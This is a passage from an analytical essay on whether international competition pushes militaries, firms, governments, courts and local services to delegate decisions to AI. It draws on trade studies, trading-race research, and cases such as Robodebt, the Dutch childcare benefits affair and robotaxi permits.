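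The two exceptions affect international competition differently. If fully autonomous weapons work, an American refusal to build them could give China an advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that they might one day be critical for defence but objected that current models were too unreliable. Refusing to conduct mass surveillance of Americans would do little to weaken the country against a foreign army. Such surveillance might help catch some spies, but its main attraction is domestic control.

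The same distinction applies across intelligence work. An agency that intercepts more messages than its linguists can read may miss an attack that a better-equipped rival would have foreseen, so it is under pressure to let software translate and sort them. But foreign services rarely dictate how quickly an agency must decide whether to open a file on a citizen or put someone on a no-fly list.

### Air defence and payroll

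Whether competition forces the armed forces to delegate depends on the task. In air defence, lack of time alone can rule out a human decision. A missile that flies at one kilometre a second and appears on radar 40 kilometres away arrives 40 seconds later. If 20 arrive together, a crew that must approve each shot separately has two seconds per missile. Navies and air defence units have therefore had automatic modes for decades. Even when a person formally decides, they may have too little time to question the software. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's software classified the returning aircraft as an incoming missile and the crew, with little time to check, fired.

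International competition does not force countries to delegate military payroll to AI. If a country spends 50 billion on defence, including 250 million on payroll administration, and AI would halve that administrative cost, declining to use it wastes 125 million, or 0.25% of the defence budget. A finance ministry would be right to complain, but no country will lose territory because of this waste.

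Promotion boards meet over months, so a rival gains nothing by deciding faster, but it would gain a great deal by picking better generals. If AI turned out to judge officers well, an army might have to use its assessments, though a board could still make the final decision. Courts martial can take weeks without helping an enemy, and soldiers may be less willing to accept discipline from a program than from an officer they can question. Most military jobs probably face less competitive pressure to delegate than air defence and more than payroll, and logistics is the largest example. Software can predict which trucks will need parts, and a person can usually correct a bad parts order before it matters.

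### Why people still decide on nuclear launch

Falling behind would seem most dangerous in nuclear weapons, yet the leading powers have publicly kept launch decisions with people. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia joined neither. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, though by most accounts officers in a bunker would have taken the last step.

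This restraint can be read as proof that competition does not force delegation, even between mortal enemies. A false alarm could destroy the country that acted on it, so each side has reason to keep a person in the decision whatever the other does, even without an international agreement. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false.

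It can also be read as evidence that there was little pressure to resist. The major powers keep missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot reliably find, so they can retaliate after an attack and gain little from deciding a few minutes faster. A state that gives up nuclear weapons altogether may have to yield to one that has them, whereas a country that gives up nuclear power mostly pays more for electricity. On this reading, competition pushes states to have the weapons, but keeping a person in the launch decision puts them at little disadvantage.

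The second reading explains more, but not everything. Land-based missiles are vulnerable to a first strike, so a state under attack has only minutes to launch them or risk losing them. That gave both superpowers some reason to automate. Perimeter suggests that Soviet planners felt this pressure, but they apparently still kept people involved. Such restraint would be harder to maintain if AI made submarines easy to find, because a state that delayed by a few minutes could then lose its ability to retaliate.

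## Traded industries and capital markets

A firm that exports, or that competes with imports at home, can lose its market within a few years even if no state threatens another. Suppose a furniture maker spends 90 to make a chair and sells it for 100, and a foreign rival starts selling a similar chair for 90. The maker will lose orders if it keeps its price, but if it matches the rival, it will earn nothing on each chair and still have to repay its bank loan. A machine that cut its costs to 80 would let it match the rival's price and still earn 10 per chair, so it has a strong reason to buy one. Firms that don't buy the machine tend to shrink or close, so the average factory becomes more automated even if no surviving manager changes her mind about automation.

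But thin margins can also hold adoption back, because firms pay for new technology largely out of profits. The maker can also respond by switching to more expensive chairs, moving the work abroad or leaving the business. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger. The best measurements come from the years when Chinese exports spread through rich countries.

### Chinese imports in Europe and America

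Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change*, followed firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared five-year changes in China's share of each industry's imports with changes in patents, computers per worker and productivity. A 10-percentage-point rise in China's share was associated with 3.2% more patents and about 3.6% more computers per worker, which would take the average workplace from 0.58 computers per worker to about 0.60. The same rise was associated with 3.6% fewer jobs and about a 25% higher rate of closure, although the closure estimate is imprecise because few firms closed. Firms with little technology did worst, and the fifth of workplaces with the fewest computers per worker were significantly more likely to close.

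These correlations could be misleading, since an industry that innovates quickly may keep Chinese goods out. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied what happened when Europe's quotas on textiles and clothing ended after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The quotas, which rich countries had begun to build up in the 1950s, covered 77% of cotton fabric products but only 2% of wool fabric products. When they ended, Chinese imports in the affected product groups rose by 240% on average. Firms that lost the most protection then increased their patents, computers and productivity faster than similar firms that lost little, and the estimated effects were larger than in the simple comparison.

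The effect was modest across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues attribute about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

American firms seem to have responded differently. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched patents to listed companies from 1991 to 2007. To isolate the growth in imports that came from China's own expansion, they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. Each percentage point of the American market that Chinese imports gained reduced the companies' patents by 1.1% to 1.4% and their spending on research and development by about 1%. Universities and government agencies did not patent less in the same fields, so the decline was probably not simply due to a lack of things left to invent.

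Autor and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. They borrow a theory from Philippe Aghion and his co-authors in which competition spurs firms close to the leader, because a new product lets them escape their rivals, but discourages firms far behind, which have little hope of catching up. American industries have wider gaps between leaders and laggards than European ones, so more of their firms would give up. Within the United States, the losses did fall mainly on weaker firms, but the difference was statistically clear for only one of the four measures of weakness.

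A simpler explanation is that the European patent result is wrong. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, point out that the patent data taper off towards the end because many applications were still pending when the data were collected. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents per firm fell by 94% both among textile firms that lost quota protection (from 0.72 to 0.042) and among the others (from 1.97 to 0.11). Bloom and colleagues had added one to every count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. With one added, the falls become 39% for the firms that lost protection and 63% for the others, so the firms facing Chinese competition appear to have done better. One of the original robustness checks should have avoided this problem, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. With the errors corrected, Chinese competition had either no significant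 effect on European patents or a negative one.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) stress in *A reply to Campbell and Mau* that the critique concerns one of their nine results. That is a fair point here, because the evidence on computers matters more for delegation than the evidence on patents. A firm that adopts AI usually buys a tool that somebody else invented. But the computer data begin in 2000, as Campbell and Mau (2019) note in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, so nobody can check whether the same firms were already buying computers faster before the quotas ended.

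In all the studies, import competition shrinks weak firms. It probably also pushes some of the survivors to adopt existing tools sooner, but there is no reliable evidence that it makes them invent more. None of these firms was banned from buying computers, so the studies measure how much competition speeds up adoption, not what a firm would lose by going without them.

Bloom and colleagues also found that imports from other rich countries had no significant effect on technology. They suggest that cheap imports make simple goods unprofitable and push firms towards better ones, while advanced imports reduce the profits on better goods too. Foreign AI could have either effect. It would resemble the Chinese competition of the 2000s if foreign factories used it to sell the same chair for less, and competition from rich countries if they used it to design a better chair.

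### Trade or desk work

If foreign competition were the main reason firms adopt AI, heavily traded industries should use it most. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on a supplement to the same survey, puts the figure at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%.

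AI use across sectors does not follow exposure to international trade. Information, professional services, education and finance lead by a wide margin, while construction, transport and agriculture lag behind, according to national figures in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Manufacturing is in the lower half. Poets&Quants for Undergrads, an American education news site, gives the Census rates as 43.7% in information, 37.6% in professional services and 36.0% in finance.

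Europe looks similar. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20.0% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, reports that the share was over 60% in information and communication and 40% in professional and scientific services. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* describes what seems to be an earlier round of the figures, in which the share was below 16% in every other sector, including manufacturing.

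The amount of desk work explains this pattern better than trade does:

| | Mostly desk work | Mostly physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded | Software and other information services: high AI use | Manufacturing: lower half |
| Mostly local | Education: high AI use | Construction: low AI use |

In the table, AI use stays high in the desk-work column whether or not an industry trades much, but drops across each row as the kind of work changes. Education is the clearest example of high use with little trade, because most schools and colleges serve local students. Professional services are a less clean comparison because the published averages combine accountants who face no foreign rivals when they prepare tax returns for local shops with engineers and consultants who sell abroad.

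Comparisons between countries also suggest that desk work helps explain AI use. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores 141 countries by how much of their work AI could speed up. The white-collar share of employment explains 91% of the variation in this score, partly because the score is an average over occupations and desk jobs rate highly. But the score also predicts actual use of generative AI, which is about 19 percentage points higher in a country that scores 0.10 higher. For scale, Burundi scores 0.14 and Luxembourg 0.37. Rich countries have both more desk work and more money for software, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in use is due to desk work alone.

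Some evidence suggests that trade drives AI adoption. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) cites an OECD finding that the sectors most integrated into global supply chains also produce the largest shares of AI patents and publications. But this finding is about inventing AI rather than using it, and software companies would invent it even without foreign rivals. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) shows that workers' use of generative AI has grown fastest in manufacturing. Foreign competition could explain this, but so could manufacturing's low starting level.

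The surveys are poorly suited to separating the two causes. Since November 2025 the Census has asked whether a firm uses AI in "any of its business functions", whereas it previously asked about producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). A steelworks whose sales office drafts emails with a chatbot now counts the same as one that lets AI run the furnace. A better test would compare firms that do the same work but face different rivals, such as payroll companies with and without foreign competitors. An even better test would use an event that suddenly exposed some firms but not others to AI-using rivals, much as the end of the textile quotas exposed some firms to more foreign competition.

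Even if differences in the amount of desk work explain which industries use AI today, exposure to trade could still determine which can stop using it. A national rule against using AI would bind a tutoring company's local rivals, but it would not bind a manufacturer's foreign rivals. Manufacturers may use little AI now only because it is not yet good enough at physical work to give their foreign rivals much of an advantage.

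How strongly competition pushes a manufacturer to automate depends on how much its human workers add to its costs. On Gervais and Jensen's estimate of price sensitivity for the average manufacturing industry, a firm whose prices are 5% above an otherwise equal rival's earns about 29% less than the rival. If keeping people in a set of jobs raises costs by 5%, the firm can hardly afford to keep them there. If it instead automates those jobs but keeps a few managers to approve large contracts and safety decisions, at an extra cost of 0.1%, it earns about 0.7% less than its rival, which most firms could bear. Cost competition therefore puts far more pressure on firms to automate routine work done by many people than final decisions made by a few. The exception is decisions that have to be fast, because the main disadvantage of a human decision-maker is then the delay.

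### Races that last ten microseconds

Share trading is the extreme case of such decisions. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00, and a sudden move in a related market makes them worth £10.01. Several rivals see the move at once and try to buy at the old price, while the seller tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer gains £10 and the others gain nothing, even if they were only slightly slower. Each firm therefore has to keep up with the fastest.

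Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They used about two months of the exchange's message data from 2015. Ordinary trading records show only the winners, but the message data also show the losers because they include failed attempts to buy or cancel. In the shares of the largest companies, a race took place about once a minute per company, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms were responsible for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the sums at stake in the world's share markets add up to about $5 billion a year.

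A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, 20,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race, so no person, however skilled, could compete. Firms that depend on winning these races have no alternative to delegating them to software, and they did so well before today's AI. The winning programs were mostly simple because complicated calculations take time, and a large language model would be far too slow.

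Races shut people out of one activity in capital markets, but few investors have to race, and the rest are barely affected. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax on trading of roughly 0.005%. A pension fund that buys £1 million of shares therefore loses about £50, and its managers can still take a week to decide which shares to buy.

### Trading, lending and investing with AI

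British financial firms commonly use AI but rarely let it make decisions alone. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of firms already used AI. Only 16% used it to assess credit risk, and another 19% planned to within three years. For algorithmic trading, 11% used it and another 9% planned to. Just over half of all uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

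The 2% figure suggests that competition had not yet pushed financial firms to remove people from most decisions. But the figure is two years old, and the technology is changing fast. More recent official work has concentrated on risks. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for waiting to see what happens and asked for stress tests that involve AI. None of this work measures how much business a firm loses by keeping people in charge.

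Lending to households is less exposed to international competition than trading, because a British rule that a person must decide every mortgage application would bind foreign-owned banks in Britain too. Borrowers would face higher fees or slower decisions. The EU's AI Act already treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and lenders will have to provide human oversight once its rules for such systems apply. Large companies can borrow abroad, so a similar rule for corporate loans could drive away some business.

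Investment management falls between forced delegation and domestic choice. Clients can move their savings to a foreign fund, and they will probably do so if its AI reliably picks better shares. That advantage tends to shrink as more funds get the same forecasts, because their buying raises the price of those shares. A fund without the forecasts would still do worse, but it could buy them and leave the final choice to a person, because a short delay rarely matters for an investment that pays off over five years.

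### Slowing everyone at once

The speed race results partly from the exchange's rules. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them at a single price. If five firms spot the same opportunity within the interval, the one that offers the best price gets the shares, and being a few microseconds ahead no longer matters. Software would still place the orders, but a longer interval could leave time for more careful programs or even for people.

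If an exchange delays every message by the same amount, the fastest firm still comes first, so a delay reduces the advantage of speed only if it exempts someone. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, but its own system updates the prices of certain waiting orders immediately, so a fast firm cannot trade against those orders at an old price.

Slower exchanges can survive. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020, partly to match markets abroad. IEX has operated alongside faster American exchanges since 2016, but it handles only a few percent of trading in American shares. Established exchanges have little reason to copy it, because they earn money by selling fast connections to trading firms that compete on speed.

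A government could require every exchange in its territory to use auctions, but shares in large companies can also trade abroad. Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s and doubled the rate in 1986. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, found that about 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares moved to London after the increase. The comparison is imperfect, because the tax made trading more expensive for everyone, while Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by about 17%. Pension funds would gain from auctions, and the firms that profit from speed would lose. Whether trading stayed would depend on whether the pension funds could still find enough sellers after some of the fast firms, which supply many of the offers, had left for an exchange abroad.

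## Public administration, courts and local services

Courts face little international competition because the parties to most disputes cannot legally choose which country hears them. A tenant in Stockholm cannot take a dispute over her flat to London, although a shareholder can move a trade there. Permits and benefits are also protected from foreign competition, since only the state concerned can grant them. Taxi rides, refuse collection and street repairs have to take place where the customer is.

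Public services and courts do face some international competition. Founders can choose where to register a company, and Estonia has offered foreigners a digital residency since 2014, partly to attract founders. Businesses can agree in a contract that another country's courts will settle their disputes. But most people who deal with a benefits office or a court cannot use another country's instead.

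When an office with no foreign rival automates, its reasons are mostly domestic, such as a tight budget or a long queue. The amount of delegation in these domains therefore roughly measures how much domestic motives can produce without international competition.

### What governments use AI for

OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that governments in 35 of 36 member countries use AI, although one use is enough to be counted. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of countries using AI for internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, and the share using it in public services from 67% to 75%. Only about a third used it in policymaking or oversight. The United States and Germany did not take part in the 2025 survey.

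The United States publishes an inventory of its federal agencies' AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 to 3,611. Brookings' percentage implies about 2,140 uses in 2024, so the two reports probably rely on different versions of that year's list. Some of the growth comes from better reporting, and some from the space agency NASA, which listed 425 uses. FedScoop describes this as a rise of roughly 2,260%, and that increase alone would be more than a quarter of the total growth on Brookings' count. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that uses at 11 agencies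 had already risen from 571 to 1,110 between 2023 and 2024.

In much of this work, AI drafts and a person decides. USITC, a small American trade agency, lists only office software that summarises meetings, sorts emails and writes first drafts in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). Across the OECD, governments most often use generative AI to help officials draft and search (56% of countries) and to write reports or summaries (42%). Brazil's Alice system looks for signs of fraud in public purchasing. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits.

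It is harder to tell how often AI decides and a person reviews. The American inventory marks 445 uses, about 12% of the total, as "high-impact", meaning that AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. The label does not show whether an official checks each case. The inventory also lacks some of the required information on safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but not in 2025, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the software was not the principal basis for a decision. But agents who follow the software's ranking may never reach the threats at the bottom.

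Australia has the clearest examples of software deciding alone, because a system there needs express authority in law to make an administrative decision under legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) sets out this requirement for people who prepare legislation. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* examined 23 agencies with such authority and found that only 17% disclosed using it. These figures include simple calculators, so they are not a count of AI. German law is stricter. Since 2017 it has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only if a statute permits them and an official would have had no discretion.

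In *AI Use by the US Government*, the security expert Bruce Schneier sees the American list as a transfer of decisions from people to machines "on a massive scale". The list supports this only weakly. Among uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage, and most entries are not high-impact. Official records could understate the problem, though. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitalised, after allowing for the growth of the AI sector. Capable offices may make fewer mistakes, or they may settle them before anyone outside notices, and the data fit both explanations.

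A benefits office does not compete with China for customers, but Brookings notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both wanted AI in government partly for national competitiveness and security. At most, government orders help American AI companies compete with their foreign rivals.

Domestic reasons are easier to connect to particular uses. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* examined 200 uses, which may not be typical, and found that about six in ten aimed to automate, streamline or personalise processes and services. The American tax agency already uses AI to help select tax returns for audit, and GAO says the agency's future funding and staffing are uncertain. The obstacles are also domestic, and Brookings describes a shortage of specialists, cautious managers and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money is available. These obstacles slow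 adoption, but nobody introduced them to keep people in charge, and a government could remove them without asking voters whether they want automated offices.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, which Australia began in 2015, used software to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The software compared tax records with the income recipients had reported to the welfare agency. Tax records showed income for the whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

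Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt averaged her earnings over 26 fortnights, which gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, so she appeared to owe money. As a lawyer explains in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, recipients then had to prove that they had no debt. People who had changed jobs several times might need payslips from years earlier.

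Robodebt's calculation was ordinary arithmetic, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that the scheme was not technically an AI system. It caused harm by applying a bad method to a huge number of people with little human checking.

The motive for Robodebt was to save money. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure. The inquiry's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". Hundreds of thousands of people received false debts. Some went without food, and the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

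The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism that had begun by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It abandoned the method while facing a court challenge, and in 2020 it agreed to repay the money. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). A democracy could therefore reverse the delegation without any other country's agreement, but it took three years of public criticism and a lawsuit.

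### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and could reclaim them later. From 2013 it used a statistical model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. The inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

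The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A mother who received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of her own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the full €10,000. Politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, especially after a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud made headlines in 2013. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded excessive repayments from them. Many fell deep into debt, and some families lost their homes.

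The Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, after upholding it for years. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and the total cost has reached billions of euros. The country has since opened a public register of government algorithms and given its data protection authority a coordinating role in supervising them.

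The model was far simpler than today's AI. Officials decided each case, and judges heard the appeals. This was the lowest degree of delegation under the definitions used here, but it still caused enormous harm because the people in charge applied a harsh rule to families that the software had flagged.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's inquiry recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023. Three years later the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). By early November the bill was still before the lower house and the government had set no date for its own draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết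 định hành chính* (2026).

The Australian government has introduced another system that staff cannot correct. Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much funding older people receive for help at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and the algorithm picks one of eight levels, worth between A$10,731 and about A$78,000 a year. The government deliberately removed the assessor's power to change the result, on the grounds that an algorithm treats thousands of people consistently, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Consistency is an advantage because two assessors can disagree about the same person, but it also means that if the algorithm undervalues dementia, it does so in every case.

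In October 2026 Australia's national ombudsman said the government had introduced its aged-care algorithm in an unreasonable way and asked for a law change to let assessors override it (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). A Senate committee has since made the same request as the ombudsman (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

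A bill to control the cost of disability support, which Parliament debated in June 2026, would let software make even decisions that need discretion, such as how much support a person needs. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher object that the bill would also remove the usual internal review of such decisions. They accept automation where clear criteria determine the answer.

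In Australia, the pressure to automate comes from the budget and a wish for uniform decisions, and it has continued despite a national scandal. Nobody in these disputes seems to argue that Australia must automate because another country has. This counts against the idea that a domain is safe if it is sheltered from international competition, though it does not show that voters wanted a human decision and could not have it.

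### Sorting, drafting and deciding in court

Courts have similar domestic reasons to use AI. The OECD points to growing caseloads, limited budgets and too few staff, and AI-written filings may add to the backlog. How much a court has delegated depends on whether software sorts the cases, drafts the documents or decides the outcome.

Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, which German lawyers generally take to mean human beings. Courts still use software for tasks other than deciding cases. In Stuttgart, where car owners filed thousands of similar suits over diesel emissions, a program called OLGA sorts appeals by features such as engine type. In Frankfurt, judges tested a program called Frauke that assembles text for rulings on delayed flights after the judge has decided the case.

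Even in Germany, software has long issued most court orders to pay an undisputed debt. The software does not examine whether the debt exists, and a debtor who objects can have a judge hear the case. The German rule for public offices is similar, allowing a machine to act alone where the decision requires no judgment.

Brazil has about 80 million pending cases and about 18,000 judges, or more than 4,000 cases per judge. Its supreme court has developed a program called Victor to sort appeals by legal issue, and in late 2024 it introduced MARIA, a generative system that drafts summaries and reports. National rules from 2025 require human supervision and leave judges responsible for their decisions. But Brazilian judges closed about 2,000 cases each in 2023, which is eight or nine per working day. A judge with less than an hour for each case will find it hard to check every draft against the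 file, even when it looks reasonable.

Chinese courts receive more than 40 million cases a year and use AI to find similar cases, check evidence and draft judgments. A court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a large language model in 2024. China's supreme court said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges and that its output is only for reference. But some courts have software that warns when a draft judgment departs from earlier ones, and a judge who expects to have to explain the difference to a superior may prefer to follow the software. These warnings can make rulings more consistent, but they also give the court's leadership a way to supervise judges, so caseload is probably not the only reason courts use AI.

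Judges formally decide disputed cases in all three countries, but they differ in how much time they have and in the consequences they face for disagreeing with the AI. Foreign competition affects neither, so Brazil could hire more judges or simplify its procedures without losing cases to foreign courts.

### Arbitration

Private arbitration is less protected from international competition because the parties can choose where it takes place. A Brazilian mining company and a Korean steelmaker can agree that arbitrators in Singapore will settle their disputes. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce the arbitrators' decision. London, Singapore, Paris and Geneva therefore compete for this work, which earns fees for their lawyers and arbitrators.

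The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing. The system analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. If the service is cheaper and companies trust it, other providers will have to offer something similar or lose small cases.

A state can only partly slow the use of AI arbitrators. France requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be human, but that rule does not extend to international arbitration. A state could also refuse to enforce awards made by AI alone, since the New York Convention lets courts reject awards that violate basic public policy. Refusing would protect a losing party's assets in that state but not those abroad.

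Even so, international competition may not force arbitrators to hand over decisions to AI. Companies with a billion dollars at stake often pay a great deal for particular arbitrators whose judgment they trust, and the arbitrators' fees are usually small compared with what the companies spend on lawyers. A cheap automated award is more attractive in a dispute over a €20,000 invoice, but a country that lost those cases would lose only some fees, which it could afford.

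### Where robotaxis may drive

Robotaxis are a useful test of whether local services are sheltered from international competition, because the technology works well enough to carry paying passengers and public authorities decide whether to allow it. According to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), Google's sister company Waymo was operating in ten American cities by June 2026, but not in New York.

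| Place | Decision | Main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| California | State regulators widened Waymo's driverless area in November 2025 | Compliance with state safety rules |
| Great Britain | In June 2025 the government brought paid pilots forward to spring 2026 | Growth, jobs and road safety |
| New York State, outside the city | The governor withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis in February 2026 | Too little support after drivers and transit workers objected |
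| New York City | Waymo's test permits expired in March 2026 | Drivers' jobs, safety and snow |
| Massachusetts | The governor's office dropped a provision allowing robotaxis in spring 2026 | Opposition from organised drivers |

New York's governor dropped her plan because it lacked support, her spokesperson said, according to Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026). Waymo had been testing eight cars in New York City, with no reported crashes. When its permits expired, the city's transport department did not say whether it would renew them. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* reports that the transport workers' union warned of lost jobs and of cars blocking ambulances, and that the mayor promised to stand by taxi drivers.

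None of the reported reasons for the American refusals involves foreign rivalry. Massachusetts came closest to considering it. Its provision to permit driverless cars was part of an economic development bill that the state presented as a way to attract investment (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). A union representing more than 70,000 drivers objected, and the governor's office dropped the provision. Capital moves more easily between American states than between most countries, so if competition for investment forced places to admit robotaxis, Massachusetts should have found it especially hard to refuse. The dispute is not over, and in October drivers' unions again warned a committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

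Sometimes a higher level of government decides against a city's wishes. In 2023, California's regulators approved unlimited robotaxi service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The city could not block the service because of state law, and foreign competition played no part.

When the US transport department announced new rules for automated vehicles in April 2025, the secretary described a race with China to innovate. That argument applies to companies that make cars and driving software and sell them in many countries, rather than to local taxi services. The United States has also barred Chinese driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year.

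Local decisions about robotaxis still affect the export industry, because a company that exports driving software needs streets to test it on and passengers who pay for its development. New York's refusal does Waymo little harm while ten other cities are open to it. If every American city refused, the company could fall behind Chinese rivals that earn money and gather data at home. National restrictions on robotaxis would therefore do some harm to an industry exposed to international competition, which a country could reduce by leaving a few cities open for testing.

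## Rising costs of public services

A benefits office does not lose clients when a foreign one automates, but it can still become more expensive to run because it competes for staff with the rest of the economy. When AI makes factories and software firms more productive and they raise wages, the office has to raise wages too. If its clerks handle no more cases than before, each case then costs more. Economists use the term "cost disease" for this rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly. This can happen without foreign competition, although foreign competition can make it worse by speeding up automation in industry.

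The American economist William Baumol developed the idea in the 1960s, at first to explain why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. An article on Scottish public services by IPPR, a British think tank, repeats his best-known example, in which a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour and neither critics nor audience would welcome an attempt to use less. Baumol's 1967 paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* extended the argument to the whole economy, and its subtitle referred to the "urban crisis" of American cities that could not pay for their services.

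### Two sectors and one wage

The simplest version of the model has two sectors, goods and public services, and uses only labour. Sasaki and Mizutani (2024), in *Public Services, Welfare, and Growth under Baumol's Cost Disease*, set it out in a few steps:

1. One worker produces A units of goods a year, or B units of public services.
2. Workers can change jobs freely, so both sectors pay the same wage, w.
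3. A unit of goods therefore costs w ÷ A, and a unit of services costs w ÷ B.
4. The cost of services relative to goods is (w ÷ B) ÷ (w ÷ A) = A ÷ B.

The wage cancels out, so the relative cost of services depends only on the gap in productivity. If productivity grows at an annual rate g in goods and not at all in services, that cost is multiplied by (1 + g)^t over t years. If g is 2%, it rises 81% over 30 years.

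The effect on public spending depends on how much service people want. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers provide public services and the other 80 make goods. If people want the same amount of service 30 years later, it still takes 20 workers, while the other 80 produce 81% more goods. Everyone earns the same wage, so services still account for 20% of spending, even though each unit costs 81% more in terms of goods.

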